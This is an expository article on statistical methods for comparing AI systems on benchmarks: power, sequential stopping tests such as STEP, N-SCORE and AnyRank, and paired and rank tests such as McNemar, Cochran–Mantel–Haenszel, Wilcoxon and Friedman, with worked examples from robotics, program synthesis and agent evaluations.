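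Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers on such methods. In the median result, the new method led its strongest competitor by 3.4 points. None of the results included an estimate of variance, and only six averaged over more than one attempt at the rewriting process. To measure the variation, Zeng and colleagues made 1,030 independent attempts. They found that confirming a 3.4-point lead with 80% power would require repeating the whole process about five times per method on SpreadsheetBench and 23 times on Terminal-Bench. Confirming a 1.2-point lead, the lower quartile of the collected results, would require 181 repetitions per method on Terminal-Bench.

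Another simulation followed the usual practice of one attempt per method, with four methods. The best method ranked first in the results 51% to 73% of the time on three benchmarks, but only 33% of the time on Terminal-Bench. Guessing would pick the best method 25% of the time.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

Suppose two methods have true success rates of 50% and 70%, and each is run five times. Fisher's test will find no significant difference 95.6% of the time. If both rates were 50%, it would find none 97.9% of the time. A nonsignificant result is almost equally likely in both cases, so it is almost no evidence for either. With 100 runs of each method and Yates's correction, the figures are 21% and 96%. A nonsignificant result is then reasonable evidence against a difference of 20 points, but it can't rule out one of 5 points.

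Kadu and colleagues also ran the insurance experiment with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It succeeded in none of the ten cases without the policy reminder and in five with it. All five discordant pairs favored the reminder, but with only five such pairs, the exact two-sided p-value can't be below 0.0625. They correctly wrote that the lack of significance was not evidence that the reminder had no effect. The mid-p value would have been 0.031.

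We also have to compare two effects directly before claiming that they differ. The reminder turned failure into success in eight of Sonnet's ten cases and five of Gemini's ten. Only Sonnet's result was significant, but Fisher's test on 8 against 5 gives a p-value of 0.35, so these results don't show that the reminder helped Sonnet more than Gemini.

Some papers now guard against these misreadings. The glossary of *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents that work over several sessions, states that one nonsignificant comparison "is not an equivalence claim". *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) calculates, for each comparison, the power to detect an effect of a fixed size at the Holm threshold. If the power is below 80%, the paper gives only the estimate and its interval and draws no conclusion from the test.

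This rule works because the effect size is set independently of the result being tested. Calculating power for the observed difference would add nothing to the p-value, as Hoenig and Heisey (2001) explained in *The Abuse of Power*. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to an "observed power" of about 50%, and larger p-values correspond to lower power, so every nonsignificant result would seem to come from a study with too little power.

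### Why significant results from few runs are exaggerated

Small experiments can also mislead when they do find a difference. With five runs each and true rates of 50% and 70%, Fisher's test finds a significant difference only 4.4% of the time. The observed gap must be at least 80 percentage points, as with 5 successes against 1 or 4 against 0. The true gap is 20 points, so every significant result exaggerates it at least fourfold. About 3% of significant results also favour the worse method.

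With ten runs each, the observed gap must be at least 50 points to be significant, and the power is only about 5%. With 100 runs, most experiments detect the difference, and the average gap among the significant results is about 22 points. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend estimating how much a significant result would exaggerate the effect, and how often it would have the wrong sign, when planning a study.

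Choosing the best of many noisy scores can make luck look like improvement, even without a significance test. Zeng and colleagues generated 100 candidate sets of instructions for an agent, ran each one 16 times on ten tasks, and estimated the success rate from using the best candidate for each task. The estimate rose from 49.2% with one candidate to 61.8% with all 100. If all 100 candidates had been equally good, lucky runs would still have brought the estimate within about 3.4 points of 61.8%. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from choosing lucky candidates.

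## Adding runs until the answer is clear

If ten runs per method give no clear answer, doing ten more and testing again raises the false-positive rate, even if each test is valid on its own. The second test adds another chance of finding a difference that isn't real.

For example, the earlier coin-tossing test on ten runs each gives a false positive in 4.1% of experiments when both true success rates are one half. With 20 runs each, the gap must be at least seven successes to be significant, and a gap that large occurs by chance in 3.8% of experiments. A researcher who adds ten more runs each only when the first test is not significant gets a false positive in 6.7% of experiments.

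With many runs and evenly spaced tests at the 0.05 level, the false-positive rate is about 8% for two tests, 14% for five, and nearly 20% for ten. Klim McPherson published the figure for ten tests in 1974 to warn doctors running clinical trials, as Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data*. With no limit on the number of runs, a significant result is certain to appear eventually.

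The error rate depends on what the researcher planned to do as well as on what they did. A researcher who stopped after finding a significant difference at ten runs still had a 6.7% risk of error if they would have added more runs after a non-significant result.

McPherson's remedy was a stricter threshold. Ten tests at the 1.07% level have a combined false-positive rate of 5%. Bonferroni's correction would require 0.5%, but successive tests share most of their data, so a less strict threshold is enough. Later designs for clinical trials let researchers spread the 5% over the trial more flexibly. In machine learning, *AdaStop* (2023) used this kind of design to compare several reinforcement-learning agents.

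### How STEP decides when to stop

Snyder and colleagues developed STEP, a test that lets an evaluator comparing two policies check the result after every run. It is meant for robotics, where runs are few and expensive. The evaluator chooses an error limit and a maximum number of runs in advance, then adds one run of each policy at a time.

After n runs of each policy, STEP uses only the baseline's success count, the new policy's success count, and n. These are the state of the experiment. For every possible state, STEP specifies whether to declare the new policy better, declare the baseline better, or continue. If the evaluator reaches the maximum number of runs and the instruction is still to continue, the test ends without a decision.

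A computer works out all these instructions before the first run:

1. It divides the error limit equally over the possible stopping times. With a limit of 5% and a maximum of 50 runs, each step adds 0.1% to the error budget.
2. It takes about 100 possible success rates that the two policies might share, and calculates the chance of reaching each state without having stopped earlier. Equal rates are the hardest case, so they also cover cases where the new policy is worse.
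3. It marks as many states as possible for stopping, provided that the total chance of a false positive stays within the budget for every shared rate. In borderline states, the instruction can be to stop with a certain probability.

If we ignore that random element, the earliest we could stop in this example is after four runs of each policy, with four successes against none. If the policies are equally good, the chance of that result is at most 1/256, or 0.39%, which is just within the 0.4% budget available by then. With a maximum of 500 runs, the budget grows ten times more slowly, and the earliest we could stop is after six runs of each, with six successes against none.

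The 5% limit applies to falsely declaring the new policy better. Declaring the baseline better requires a second test in the opposite direction, so a researcher who wants at most a 5% chance of declaring either policy better when the two are equal should allow 2.5% in each direction.

In simulations with a maximum of 500 runs, repeating Barnard's fixed-size test after every run exceeded the 5% limit. STEP and two older sequential methods stayed within it. Lai's method, one of the older two, relies on a normal approximation and does poorly when success rates are close to 0% or 100%. The other, which the paper calls SAVI (for "safe, anytime-valid inference"), has no maximum number of runs but detects small differences less often.

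### How many runs STEP saves

Snyder and colleagues compared two versions of a robot policy, Octo-Base and Octo-Small, on three simulated tasks. They had 500 runs per policy on each task and checked when each sequential test would have stopped:

| Task | Success rates | SAVI | Lai | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon on towel | 8.4% and 38.6% | 33 | 36 | 36 |
| Eggplant in basket | 40.0% and 56.4% | 192 | 125 | 131 |
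| Stack cube | 0.0% and 3.0% | 329 | 417 | 225 |
| Total runs per policy | | 554 | 578 | 392 |

STEP needed 162 fewer runs per policy than SAVI and 186 fewer than Lai's method, a 32% reduction that is the paper's main result. Most of the advantage came from the cube-stacking task, where both success rates were close to zero. Lai's method needed slightly fewer runs on the eggplant task.

These totals also come from a single sequence of results. When Snyder and colleagues simulated 400 new sequences with the same success rates, STEP needed 499 runs on average, compared with 606 and 672. That is 18% and 26% fewer runs, respectively.

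All three methods needed far fewer than the 1,500 runs per policy in the full data. But 500 runs is far more than a fixed design needs for a gap as large as the one on the spoon task. A researcher who knew the gap in advance could get 80% power with about 35 runs per policy at the same error limit, but a sequential test doesn't require guessing the gap.

The maximum number of runs matters more than Snyder and colleagues suggest. In a real towel-folding experiment, two policies succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 runs each. STEP would have stopped after 19 runs with a maximum of 50 and after 23 with a maximum of 500, so they concluded that the choice had little effect. In their simulated repeats of the same comparison, however, the average number of runs before stopping rose from 18.9 with the lower maximum to 28.3 with the higher one. An evaluator can't avoid these extra runs by starting with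 a low maximum and raising it later, because the guarantee holds only for the maximum chosen in advance.

Sequential tests save runs when two policies clearly differ, but can require a larger maximum number of runs than a fixed-size test when the policies are close. On a task of putting a carrot on a plate, none of the methods reached a decision after 100 runs per policy, either for 59% against 68% or for 68% against 76%. Snyder and colleagues estimated that even an ideal sequential test, designed with knowledge of the true rates, would need a maximum of about 500 runs to have 80% power. A fixed-size one-sided test would need roughly 350 for the first comparison and 390 for the second.

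STEP also assumes that runs are independent and that conditions stay the same. Snyder and colleagues ran their robot trials in random order so that wear or changes in lighting would affect both policies equally. The order matters even more if the experiment may stop early. The towel experiment used five starting positions with ten runs each. If the evaluator had finished one position before moving to the next, stopping after 19 runs would have left three untested.

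### Betting on the better method

STEP works only with success or failure, so a run that completes 90% of a task counts as the same failure as one where the robot never moves. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) introduced N-SCORE, a sequential test for any score between 0 and 1.

N-SCORE measures evidence as winnings from a series of bets. We start with a stake of 1. Before each pair of runs, we choose a fraction ξ of the stake to bet on the new policy. If the new policy then scores r1 and the baseline scores r0, the new stake is

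old stake × (1 + ξ(r1 − r0))

If the new policy is no better on average, the bets are fair at best, so the stake can't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20. We can therefore check the stake after every run and declare the new policy better as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false positive. To limit this risk to 1%, we would wait until the stake reaches 100.

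Statisticians call such a stake an e-value, meaning a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis holds. Dividing 1 by the highest stake so far gives a p-value that remains valid whenever we decide to stop. (The theorem in *Beyond Binary Success* describes the guarantee as a limit on the probability that the null hypothesis is true after a rejection, which is a different quantity. The proof establishes the usual limit on false positives.)

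Suppose each run succeeds or fails and we always bet half the stake. The stake grows by a factor of 1.5 when only the new policy succeeds, halves when only the baseline does, and otherwise stays the same. Eight wins without a loss bring it to 25.6, enough to stop. If we always bet everything, five wins are enough, but one loss leaves us with nothing.

N-SCORE uses earlier results to choose the bet that should make the stake grow fastest. A bad choice wastes runs but can't cause extra false positives, because the evaluator makes each bet before seeing the next scores.

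The 2015 program synthesis table shows how much the required number of runs can vary. If the observed success rates were the true ones and we always bet the best constant fraction, the stake would typically reach 20 after about:

- 14 runs per method for lexicase against tournament selection on Replace Space with Newline (51 and 8 successes)
- 130 runs for lexicase selection against fitness sharing on Mirror Image (78 and 64)
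- 7,400 runs for the same two methods on Median (45 and 43).

The 100 runs that Helmuth and Spector used were far more than the first comparison needed and far too few for the third.

On success-or-failure data, STEP remains the better test. In simulations with a maximum of 1,000 runs, it took 95 runs per policy on average, compared with 118 for the version of N-SCORE designed for two outcomes. N-SCORE's advantage comes from using more detailed scores. On five simulated tasks from the Toyota study of broadly trained robot policies, a fixed design used 2,000 runs in total, while STEP needed 1,280 and N-SCORE, using scores for partial completion, needed 598. On five real-robot tasks, the totals were 500 for the fixed design, 376 for STEP and 286 for N-SCORE.

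Most of this saving comes from the partial scores. With the same scores, an older betting method called WSR needed 604 simulated runs, almost the same as N-SCORE, and 260 real runs, fewer than N-SCORE. A policy can make more progress on average and still finish the task less often, so a higher average partial score does not establish a higher success rate.

### Several tasks and several policies

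The simplest way to combine sequential tests is to divide the error limit among them. Snyder and colleagues ran STEP on each of their three simulated tasks with a limit of 1%, for a combined limit of 3%, and claimed that Octo-Small was better on all three.

This was stricter than necessary. The claim requires all three tests to succeed, so it needed no correction, and the chance of making it falsely was at most 1%.

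When several policies are compared, Holm's correction would be more powerful than Bonferroni's, but it is harder to use in a sequential experiment because the differences found so far affect its thresholds, the choice of policies to run next, and when the runs stop. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by using N-SCORE's p-values, which remain valid whenever the evaluator stops.

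Five policies make ten pairs. If the overall limit is 10%, as in most of the AnyRank experiments, each pair starts with 1%, so its stake must reach 100. Once AnyRank has decided a pair, it divides that pair's share among those still undecided. The last undecided pair can use the full 10%, so its stake only has to reach 10. With equal starting shares, these thresholds are the same as Holm's.

AnyRank uses the current shares to choose which policy to run next, favouring undecided pairs with large shares and, within a pair, the policy with fewer runs. It can also conclude without extra runs that A beats C if A beats B and B beats C. The evaluator can stop at any time and get a partial ranking that has at most a 10% chance of containing any error.

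That guarantee assumes no two policies are exactly equal. AnyRank tests both directions of each pair at the full limit, so an exact tie could double the risk of wrongly declaring a winner. Badithela and colleagues consider exact ties very unlikely in complex robot tasks and recommend halving the limit if ties are possible.

The evaluator can also give larger starting shares to pairs that look easy to separate in simulation. A bad guess means more runs but doesn't weaken the guarantee, as long as the evaluator sets the shares before the first real run. Even a good guess may not help much. On a towel-folding task where simulated and real performance agreed closely, using the simulations reduced the number of runs only from 204 to 195.

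The paper reports savings of up to 50% compared with a sequential Bonferroni correction, but that is the best case. On synthetic data, AnyRank's advantage varied widely:

| Policies | Maximum runs per policy | AnyRank: total runs | AnyRank: pairs decided | Bonferroni: total runs | Bonferroni: pairs decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 1,102 | 9 of 10 | 1,170 | 9 of 10 |
| 10 | 500 | 2,480 | 44 of 45 | 2,855 | 43 of 45 |
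| 20 | 500 | 9,075 | 182 of 190 | 9,220 | 175 of 190 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 3,259 | 45 of 45 | 5,191 | 45 of 45 |

Badithela and colleagues also compared AnyRank with Bradley–Terry models, which rank competitors from head-to-head preferences. The RoboArena robot leaderboard uses these models. With seven policies and 5,106 runs, AnyRank could not separate the top five, while the Bradley–Terry models ranked all seven but gave different rankings depending on the amount of data.

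The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. In one of the paper's examples, one policy always scores 0.8 or 0.9, while another scores 1 on 70% of runs and 0 on the rest. The first has the higher average, 0.85 against 0.7, but the second wins 70% of direct comparisons. A Bradley–Terry ranking therefore places the second policy higher, which is wrong only if the goal is the highest average score.

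### When to fix the number of runs

Sequential tests are most useful when each run takes a lot of time or resources and results arrive one at a time. If a computing cluster can finish all 100 runs of every method overnight, stopping early saves computing time but not much waiting, and a fixed number of runs is simpler to plan and report.

A fixed number of runs is also better for measuring how large a difference is. Tests that stop early tend to stop when the observed gap happens to be large. In the most extreme case, STEP can stop at four successes against none, an observed gap of 100 percentage points, even if the true gap is much smaller.

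For language models, *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) suggests instead continuing the evaluation until the estimate is precise enough. Its Bayesian estimates depend only on the data and the prior assumptions, whatever the reason for stopping. But this approach does not limit false positives the way STEP does, and its results may be unreliable if the model changes during the evaluation or the evaluator chooses questions adaptively.

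Showing that two methods perform about equally well usually takes as many runs as a researcher can do. Sujit and colleagues ran each version of their robot policies 100 times on each of four real tasks, with matched starting conditions and an experimenter who did not know which version was running. For one model, π0.5, the versions' overall success rates were 79.0% and 78.5%. After 400 runs each, the 90% interval for the difference ran from −3.0 to +4.0 points, too wide to establish equivalence within the three-point margin they used in simulation. STEP could not have established equivalence either, because its only possible outcomes are that one policy is better or that there is no decision.

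A benchmark with many different tasks is informative as a whole only if the evaluator runs all of it. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) warns that a partial evaluation can reach a confident result on a narrow group of tasks and miss others that would have changed it. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) avoids this by checking the results only after complete passes through the benchmark, so every model attempts every task. It controls the family-wise error rate at every check, so the number of passes can vary.

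## Combining tasks: pooled counts, paired tests and rank tests

In the 2018 study, shrinking UMAD had significant wins over the benchmark operators on eleven tasks and size-neutral UMAD on nine, but Helmuth and colleagues found no significant difference between the two variants on any task. Their total successes across the table were also almost the same, at 1,008 of 2,500 runs for shrinking UMAD and 1,000 of 2,500 for size-neutral UMAD.

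Both variants won on the same eight tasks. Shrinking UMAD also won on Negative to Zero, Scrabble Score and Syllables, and size-neutral UMAD also won on String Lengths Backwards. On Negative to Zero, the benchmark operators had 62 successes in 100 runs, shrinking UMAD had 82 and size-neutral UMAD had 80, so a difference of two successes determined which variant was credited with a win.

### Why tallies measure power as well as merit

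A task enters the tally only if the test had enough power to find the difference. If the observed success rates stayed the same and only the number of runs changed, the number of wins over the benchmark operators at Holm's first threshold would be:

| Runs per method | Size-neutral UMAD | Shrinking UMAD |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 5 | about 5 |
| 100 | 9 | 11 |
| 400 | 16 | 16 |

The methods are equally good in all three rows. A tally of nine therefore means little without the number of runs, and tallies from studies of different sizes are not comparable.

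Ranking methods by how many rivals beat them has a similar problem. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) gives each method a rank equal to the number of rivals that significantly outperform it after Holm's correction, so the best possible rank is 0. A mediocre method with very noisy results could also get a 0, because no rival could significantly outperform it. The paper bases its conclusions on an effect size, Cliff's δ, rather than on this ranking alone. Cliff's δ measures how often one method's results beat another's, and the paper treats a negligible δ as no difference, whatever the p-value. This protects against trivial differences that become significant in large data sets, but not against low power.

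A simple improvement is the sign test, which counts the tasks on which each method had more successes, whether or not the difference was significant. Size-neutral UMAD beat the benchmark operators on 20 tasks, lost on two and tied on three. If both methods were equally likely to win each untied task, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.0001. Between the two UMAD variants, the split is ten tasks to nine, with six ties.

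### Pooling runs from different tasks

Another approach is to add up the successes over all tasks and run a single chi-squared test on the totals. Suppose method A solves six of ten tasks on every run, and method B solves four of those six on every run and none of the others. With ten runs per task, A has 60 successes in 100 runs and B has 40. With Yates's correction, the p-value is 0.007.

If we instead score each method once per task, A and B agree on eight tasks and differ on two, both of which favour A. If the methods were equally good, two differences would favour the same method half the time, so the p-value is 0.5.

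The two results differ so much because the second test treats the tasks as the source of random variation. It addresses the population question of whether A would also do better on other tasks of this kind. Two tasks provide almost no evidence about that, however often we repeat them. With 100 runs per task instead of ten, the pooled p-value would fall below 10⁻¹⁷, but the methods would still differ on only two tasks.

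The benchmark question is whether A is better on these ten tasks. The evidence for that is much stronger than a p-value of 0.007 would indicate, because A succeeded all ten times on each of two tasks where B always failed, and B was never ahead on any task.

The pooled p-value is too small for testing whether the difference holds across the wider population of tasks, and too large for testing whether it holds on the benchmark's own tasks. It would be correct if each of the 200 runs had used a new task drawn at random, but benchmarks are not usually run that way.

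Pooling can even reverse a result if the methods have different numbers of runs on each task. Suppose these are the results for an easy task and a hard one:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Hard task | 24 of 80 (30%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Pooled | 43 of 100 | 77 of 100 |

A has the higher success rate on both tasks but looks far worse overall, because most of its runs were on the hard task. This is Simpson's paradox. It can happen when an evaluator stops early on some tasks or leaves out runs that crashed.

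### The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test

We can combine tasks without mixing their difficulties by comparing the methods within each task and then adding up the differences. William Cochran proposed a test of this kind in 1954, and Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published a slightly different version in 1959.

For each task, we calculate how many successes method A would have on average if the two methods were equally good on that task. With equal numbers of runs, this is half of their combined successes. We then add up A's surpluses and shortfalls over all tasks and compare the total with the amount it would vary by chance. If each method makes n runs per task, the statistic simplifies to

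χ² = (2n − 1) × D² / Σ s(2n − s)

Here D is the difference between the methods' total successes, s is their combined number of successes on one task, and Σ sums s(2n − s) over the tasks. The statistic has one degree of freedom. For a single task, it equals the ordinary chi-squared statistic multiplied by (2n − 1)/(2n).

A task that both methods always solve, or that both never solve, adds nothing to either part of the formula. In the ten-task example, D is 20 and only two tasks contribute to the sum, each adding 10 × 10. The statistic is 19 × 400/200, or 38, and the p-value is below 10⁻⁸. In the Simpson's paradox example, the general form of the test puts A slightly ahead, with a p-value of 0.46.

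For size-neutral UMAD against the benchmark operators, the pooled chi-squared statistic is 91 and the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel statistic is 196. The pooled test has less power because it treats differences in difficulty between tasks as random noise. Those differences are large here, with success rates in that table ranging from 0% to 100%.

With equal numbers of runs, the test compares the methods' average success rates, giving each task the same weight, so opposite differences can cancel out. In the comparison of PushGP with GPT-4o by Hernandez and colleagues, PushGP had 56 successes on Fuel Cost and 56 on Twitter, while GPT-4o with one of its prompts had 100 and 11. Tested separately, each difference is highly significant, but the combined p-value for these two tasks is 0.91. That result is correct because the averages are almost the same, but a reader who saw only this p-value would miss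 the main finding, which is that each method did much better than the other on one of the tasks.

The test also treats the tasks as fixed. It accounts for chance in the runs but not in the choice of tasks, so its result applies only to the tasks in the benchmark and can't be generalized to the wider population of tasks.

### One run per task

The usual chi-squared test assumes two independent samples. That assumption fails when two models each attempt the same 72 tasks once and succeed on, say, 43 and 37 of them, because a task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. The difference between their scores therefore varies less than the test assumes.

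McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses the pairing. We sort the tasks into four groups:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | a | b |
| A fails | c | d |

With n tasks, A's score is (a + b)/n and B's is (a + c)/n, so the difference is (b − c)/n. Only the discordant pairs, counted by b and c, affect which method is ahead. If the methods are equally good, a discordant pair is equally likely to favour either one, so b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The exact p-value comes from this binomial distribution. With many discordant pairs, (b − c)²/(b + c) approximately follows the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

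Tran, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Measure First, Then Allocate*, give an example in which, out of 100 tasks, 12 favour a new version of an agent and 4 favour the old one. The one-sided p-value is the chance of at least 12 heads in 16 fair coin tosses, which is 0.038. A one-sided test is reasonable when the only decision is whether to adopt the new version. The two-sided p-value is 0.077.

They used the test to decide which edits to an agent's scaffold to keep. A common rule is to keep any edit that raises the score. If an edit has no real effect and the scores are not tied, the new score is higher about half the time. On one benchmark, this rule accepted 43.3% of 1,440 edits that had no effect.

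A stricter test will also miss some real improvements. In one live experiment, the rule already in use kept two helpful edits and one harmful one, while McNemar's test kept none. In another, the existing rule kept three helpful edits, while McNemar's test kept two after more than twice as many runs. The test is still the better choice if a harmful edit would do serious damage.

### When six improvements are not enough

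*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (Rykhtik, 2026) tested two small language models on 72 programming tasks. If an answer failed visible checks, the model could try again from scratch or repair its first answer. Separate hidden tests decided the final score.

For one model, trying again raised the score from 37 tasks to 43. Six tasks improved and none got worse. The chi-squared test for independent samples would give a p-value of 0.31, while McNemar's exact test gives 0.031. But Rykhtik had planned four comparisons, so Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by four, to 0.125, and none of the four was significant.

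With six discordant pairs, the lowest possible p-value was 0.031. Passing Holm's first threshold for four tests would have required at least eight discordant pairs, all in the same direction. The lack of significance therefore reflects the small number of tasks that changed, and Rykhtik correctly avoids concluding that trying again has no effect.

In this comparison, the model tried again only after failing the visible checks, and those checks never rejected a correct first answer. No task could get worse, so the coin-tossing assumption that gains and losses are equally likely did not really fit. Six improvements and no losses is therefore less surprising than it looks, and testing that assumption makes little sense. It is more useful to ask how large the gain is and how often the checks would reject a correct answer on other tasks.

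Some researchers leave out comparisons with few discordant pairs. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots hedge their claims more with some conversation partners than with others. They excluded any comparison with fewer than 20 discordant pairs as underpowered. This rule doesn't bias the direction of the results, because the total number of discordant pairs doesn't indicate which side they favour. They probably lost little by using it, since they had at least 10,000 starting posts per comparison. On a benchmark of a few hundred tasks, the same rule would discard some very clear results.

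### Cochran's Q and pairs of models

*CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 185 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 14 tasks that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed, and Gemini solved none that Claude missed. The exact p-value for this difference is 0.0001, but a rule requiring at least 20 discordant pairs would have excluded the comparison.

They first tested all seven models together with Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two methods. If k methods attempt the same tasks, C is the number of tasks that one method solves, R is the number of methods that solve one task, and T is the total number of successes, then

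Q = (k − 1)(kΣC² − T²) / (kT − ΣR²)

The first sum is over methods and the second over tasks. Tasks that every method or no method solves add nothing to the denominator, and with two methods Q equals (b − c)²/(b + c). When the methods are equally good and there are enough informative tasks, Q approximately follows the chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. In this study, Q was 121.7 with six degrees of freedom, which is overwhelming evidence that the models are not all equally good. Pairwise McNemar tests with Holm's correction then found significant differences in 12 of the 21 pairs.

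Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol each solved 183 tasks, including two that the other missed. The p-value is 1, but with only four discordant pairs, the test could not have found a significant difference however those pairs were split. The benchmark is nearly too easy for comparing these two models.

Statistical tests cannot correct for mistakes in the scoring. When Siddeeq and colleagues audited their tasks and regraded the same programs, 9.0% of the results changed. Among the models given the standard prompt, the gap between the best and the worst grew from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points.

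Authors should publish the discordant counts, because readers can work out only a range for them from the two scores. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system that lets an AI agent return to an earlier point in its work. They took 50 failed attempts and restarted each one twice from the same state. The agent recovered in 15 cases when it could go back and in 4 when it could only continue. The paper doesn't report a significance test for this comparison. The discordant counts must lie between 11 against 0 and 15 against 4, so the exact McNemar p-value is between 0.001 and 0.02, and the difference is significant whichever counts are right.

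### Several runs per task

A single run per task doesn't show how much results vary between runs. In their main comparison, Zhuang and colleagues ran 82 tasks three times with each of eight combinations of model and strategy. All three runs had the same outcome in only 74.7% of the 656 sets. McNemar's test is still valid with one run per task, but many of the discordant pairs will be due to chance, which reduces the test's power.

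In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) ran some of their simulated household robots three times on each task. They applied McNemar's test to each run separately and kept the largest of the three p-values. This prevents a claim from resting on one lucky run, but it makes poor use of the data, because a fourth run could only raise the largest p-value or leave it unchanged. More runs would therefore never make a real difference easier to detect.

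It is usually better to average the runs, so that each method has one success rate per task, and then compare those averages across tasks. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test does this for two methods:

1. Subtract one method's success rate from the other's on every task, and drop the tasks with no difference.
2. Rank the remaining differences by size, ignoring their direction. The smallest gets rank 1, and tied differences share the average of their ranks.
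3. Add up the ranks of the differences that favour each method, and compare the two sums.

If neither method is better, each difference is equally likely to favour either one, and the two rank sums should be similar. The signed-rank test uses more information than the sign test because it gives larger differences more weight. It loses this advantage with one run per task, because every nonzero difference then has the same size. For this reason, Siddeeq and colleagues rejected signed-rank tests for their success scores, though they used them for measures such as code style.

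Size-neutral and growing UMAD had different success counts on 20 tasks. The ranks of these differences sum to 181.5 in favour of size-neutral UMAD and 28.5 in favour of growing UMAD (p = 0.004). The table below compares size-neutral UMAD, which had 1,000 successes in total, with four of the other methods. The p-values are not corrected for the number of pairs.

| Compared with | Total successes | Tasks with a significant difference | Pooled chi-squared | Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel | Wilcoxon |
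|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking UMAD | 1,008 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| HAHD | 943 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.08 |
| Growing UMAD | 861 | 2 | 0.00005 | below 10⁻⁹ | 0.004 |
| Benchmark operators | 682 | 9 | below 10⁻²⁰ | below 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.0001 |

Helmuth and colleagues described HAHD as appearing "somewhat weaker" than size-neutral UMAD, although it was not significantly worse on any task. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test gives moderate evidence that HAHD is weaker on these 25 tasks. The Wilcoxon test gives less evidence because size-neutral UMAD's lead is inconsistent. HAHD did better on six tasks, including Syllables, where it had 13 more successes. We should therefore be less confident that size-neutral UMAD would also do better on new tasks.

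### Average ranks and the Nemenyi test

Many machine-learning papers follow a protocol that Janez Demšar published in 2006. He recommended the Wilcoxon test for two methods. For more than two, he recommended ranking the methods on each task, averaging the ranks over the tasks, and applying the Friedman test to those averages. In the 2018 table, with 1 as the best rank, they are:

| Method | Average rank |
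|---|---|
| Size-neutral UMAD | 2.50 |
| Shrinking UMAD | 2.70 |
| HAHD | 3.28 |
| High-rate replacement | 3.52 |
| Growing UMAD | 3.96 |
| Benchmark operators | 5.04 |

If k methods were equally good, each would have an average rank near (k + 1)/2, or 3.5 here. With N tasks, the Friedman statistic is 12N/(k(k + 1)) times the sum of the squared differences between the methods' average ranks and that value. It is 30.5 for this table, or 36.6 after the standard adjustment for ties. With five degrees of freedom, the adjusted statistic gives a p-value below 0.00001.

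The Nemenyi test then compares each pair of methods. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than a critical difference, q√(k(k + 1)/6N). Here q depends on the number of methods and is 2.85 for six methods at the 5% level, so the critical difference is 1.51. The benchmark operators are significantly worse than every method except growing UMAD. Papers often show these results in a critical difference diagram, which places the methods along a line by average rank and uses bars to join those that don't differ significantly.

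In 2016, Alessio Benavoli, Giorgio Corani and Francesca Mangili argued against follow-up tests based on average ranks, because the comparison between two methods then depends on which other methods are in the table. Suppose A beats B on six tasks and loses to it on four. With only these two methods, A has the better average rank, 1.4 against 1.6. If we add three methods that fall between B and A on the four tasks B wins, and below both on the other six, A's average rank becomes 2.6 while B's stays at 1.6. B now appears clearly better, although neither method's results have changed.

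The 2018 table shows a milder version of this effect. Size-neutral and growing UMAD are 1.46 ranks apart, just short of the critical difference of 1.51. If we remove the benchmark operators, the gap shrinks to 1.30, because growing UMAD no longer loses a place on the tasks where those operators beat it. But the critical difference falls to 1.22, so the gap becomes significant.

Benavoli and colleagues recommended pairwise tests such as the Wilcoxon test instead. The Wilcoxon p-value for two methods depends only on the results of those two methods, although a Holm correction still depends on which other pairs are in the family. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026), for example, cites this advice when comparing ways of training models that make predictions from tables of data. It averages the results over repeated splits of each data set and over several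 kinds of model, then compares each pair of training methods using Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction.

Other papers combine the two approaches. *Adaptive Acquisition Selection for Bayesian Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) compares 38 methods on 50 problems, with ten repetitions of each. It runs a Friedman test, then uses Wilcoxon tests only to compare the new method with each rival, which reduces the number of pairwise comparisons from 703 to 37.

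*MARS* (2026) raises a different objection, that rank-based tests ignore how large the differences are. This is true of the Friedman and Nemenyi tests, in which a lead of one success counts as much as a lead of 50 if no other method falls between the two. It is only partly true of the Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size but ignores the gaps between them. For example, size-neutral UMAD leads growing UMAD by 49 successes on X-Word Lines and by 17 on Syllables, but these differences get ranks 20 and 19. Readers therefore also need the average difference to judge whether a significant result matters.

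### How many tasks these tests need

Once we average the runs, the number of tasks limits how small the p-value can be. The smallest exact p-value from the Wilcoxon test is 2/2^m, which occurs when all m tasks favour the same method. Five tasks therefore can't reach 0.05, and with six methods and 15 pairs, it takes at least ten tasks to reach Holm's first threshold.

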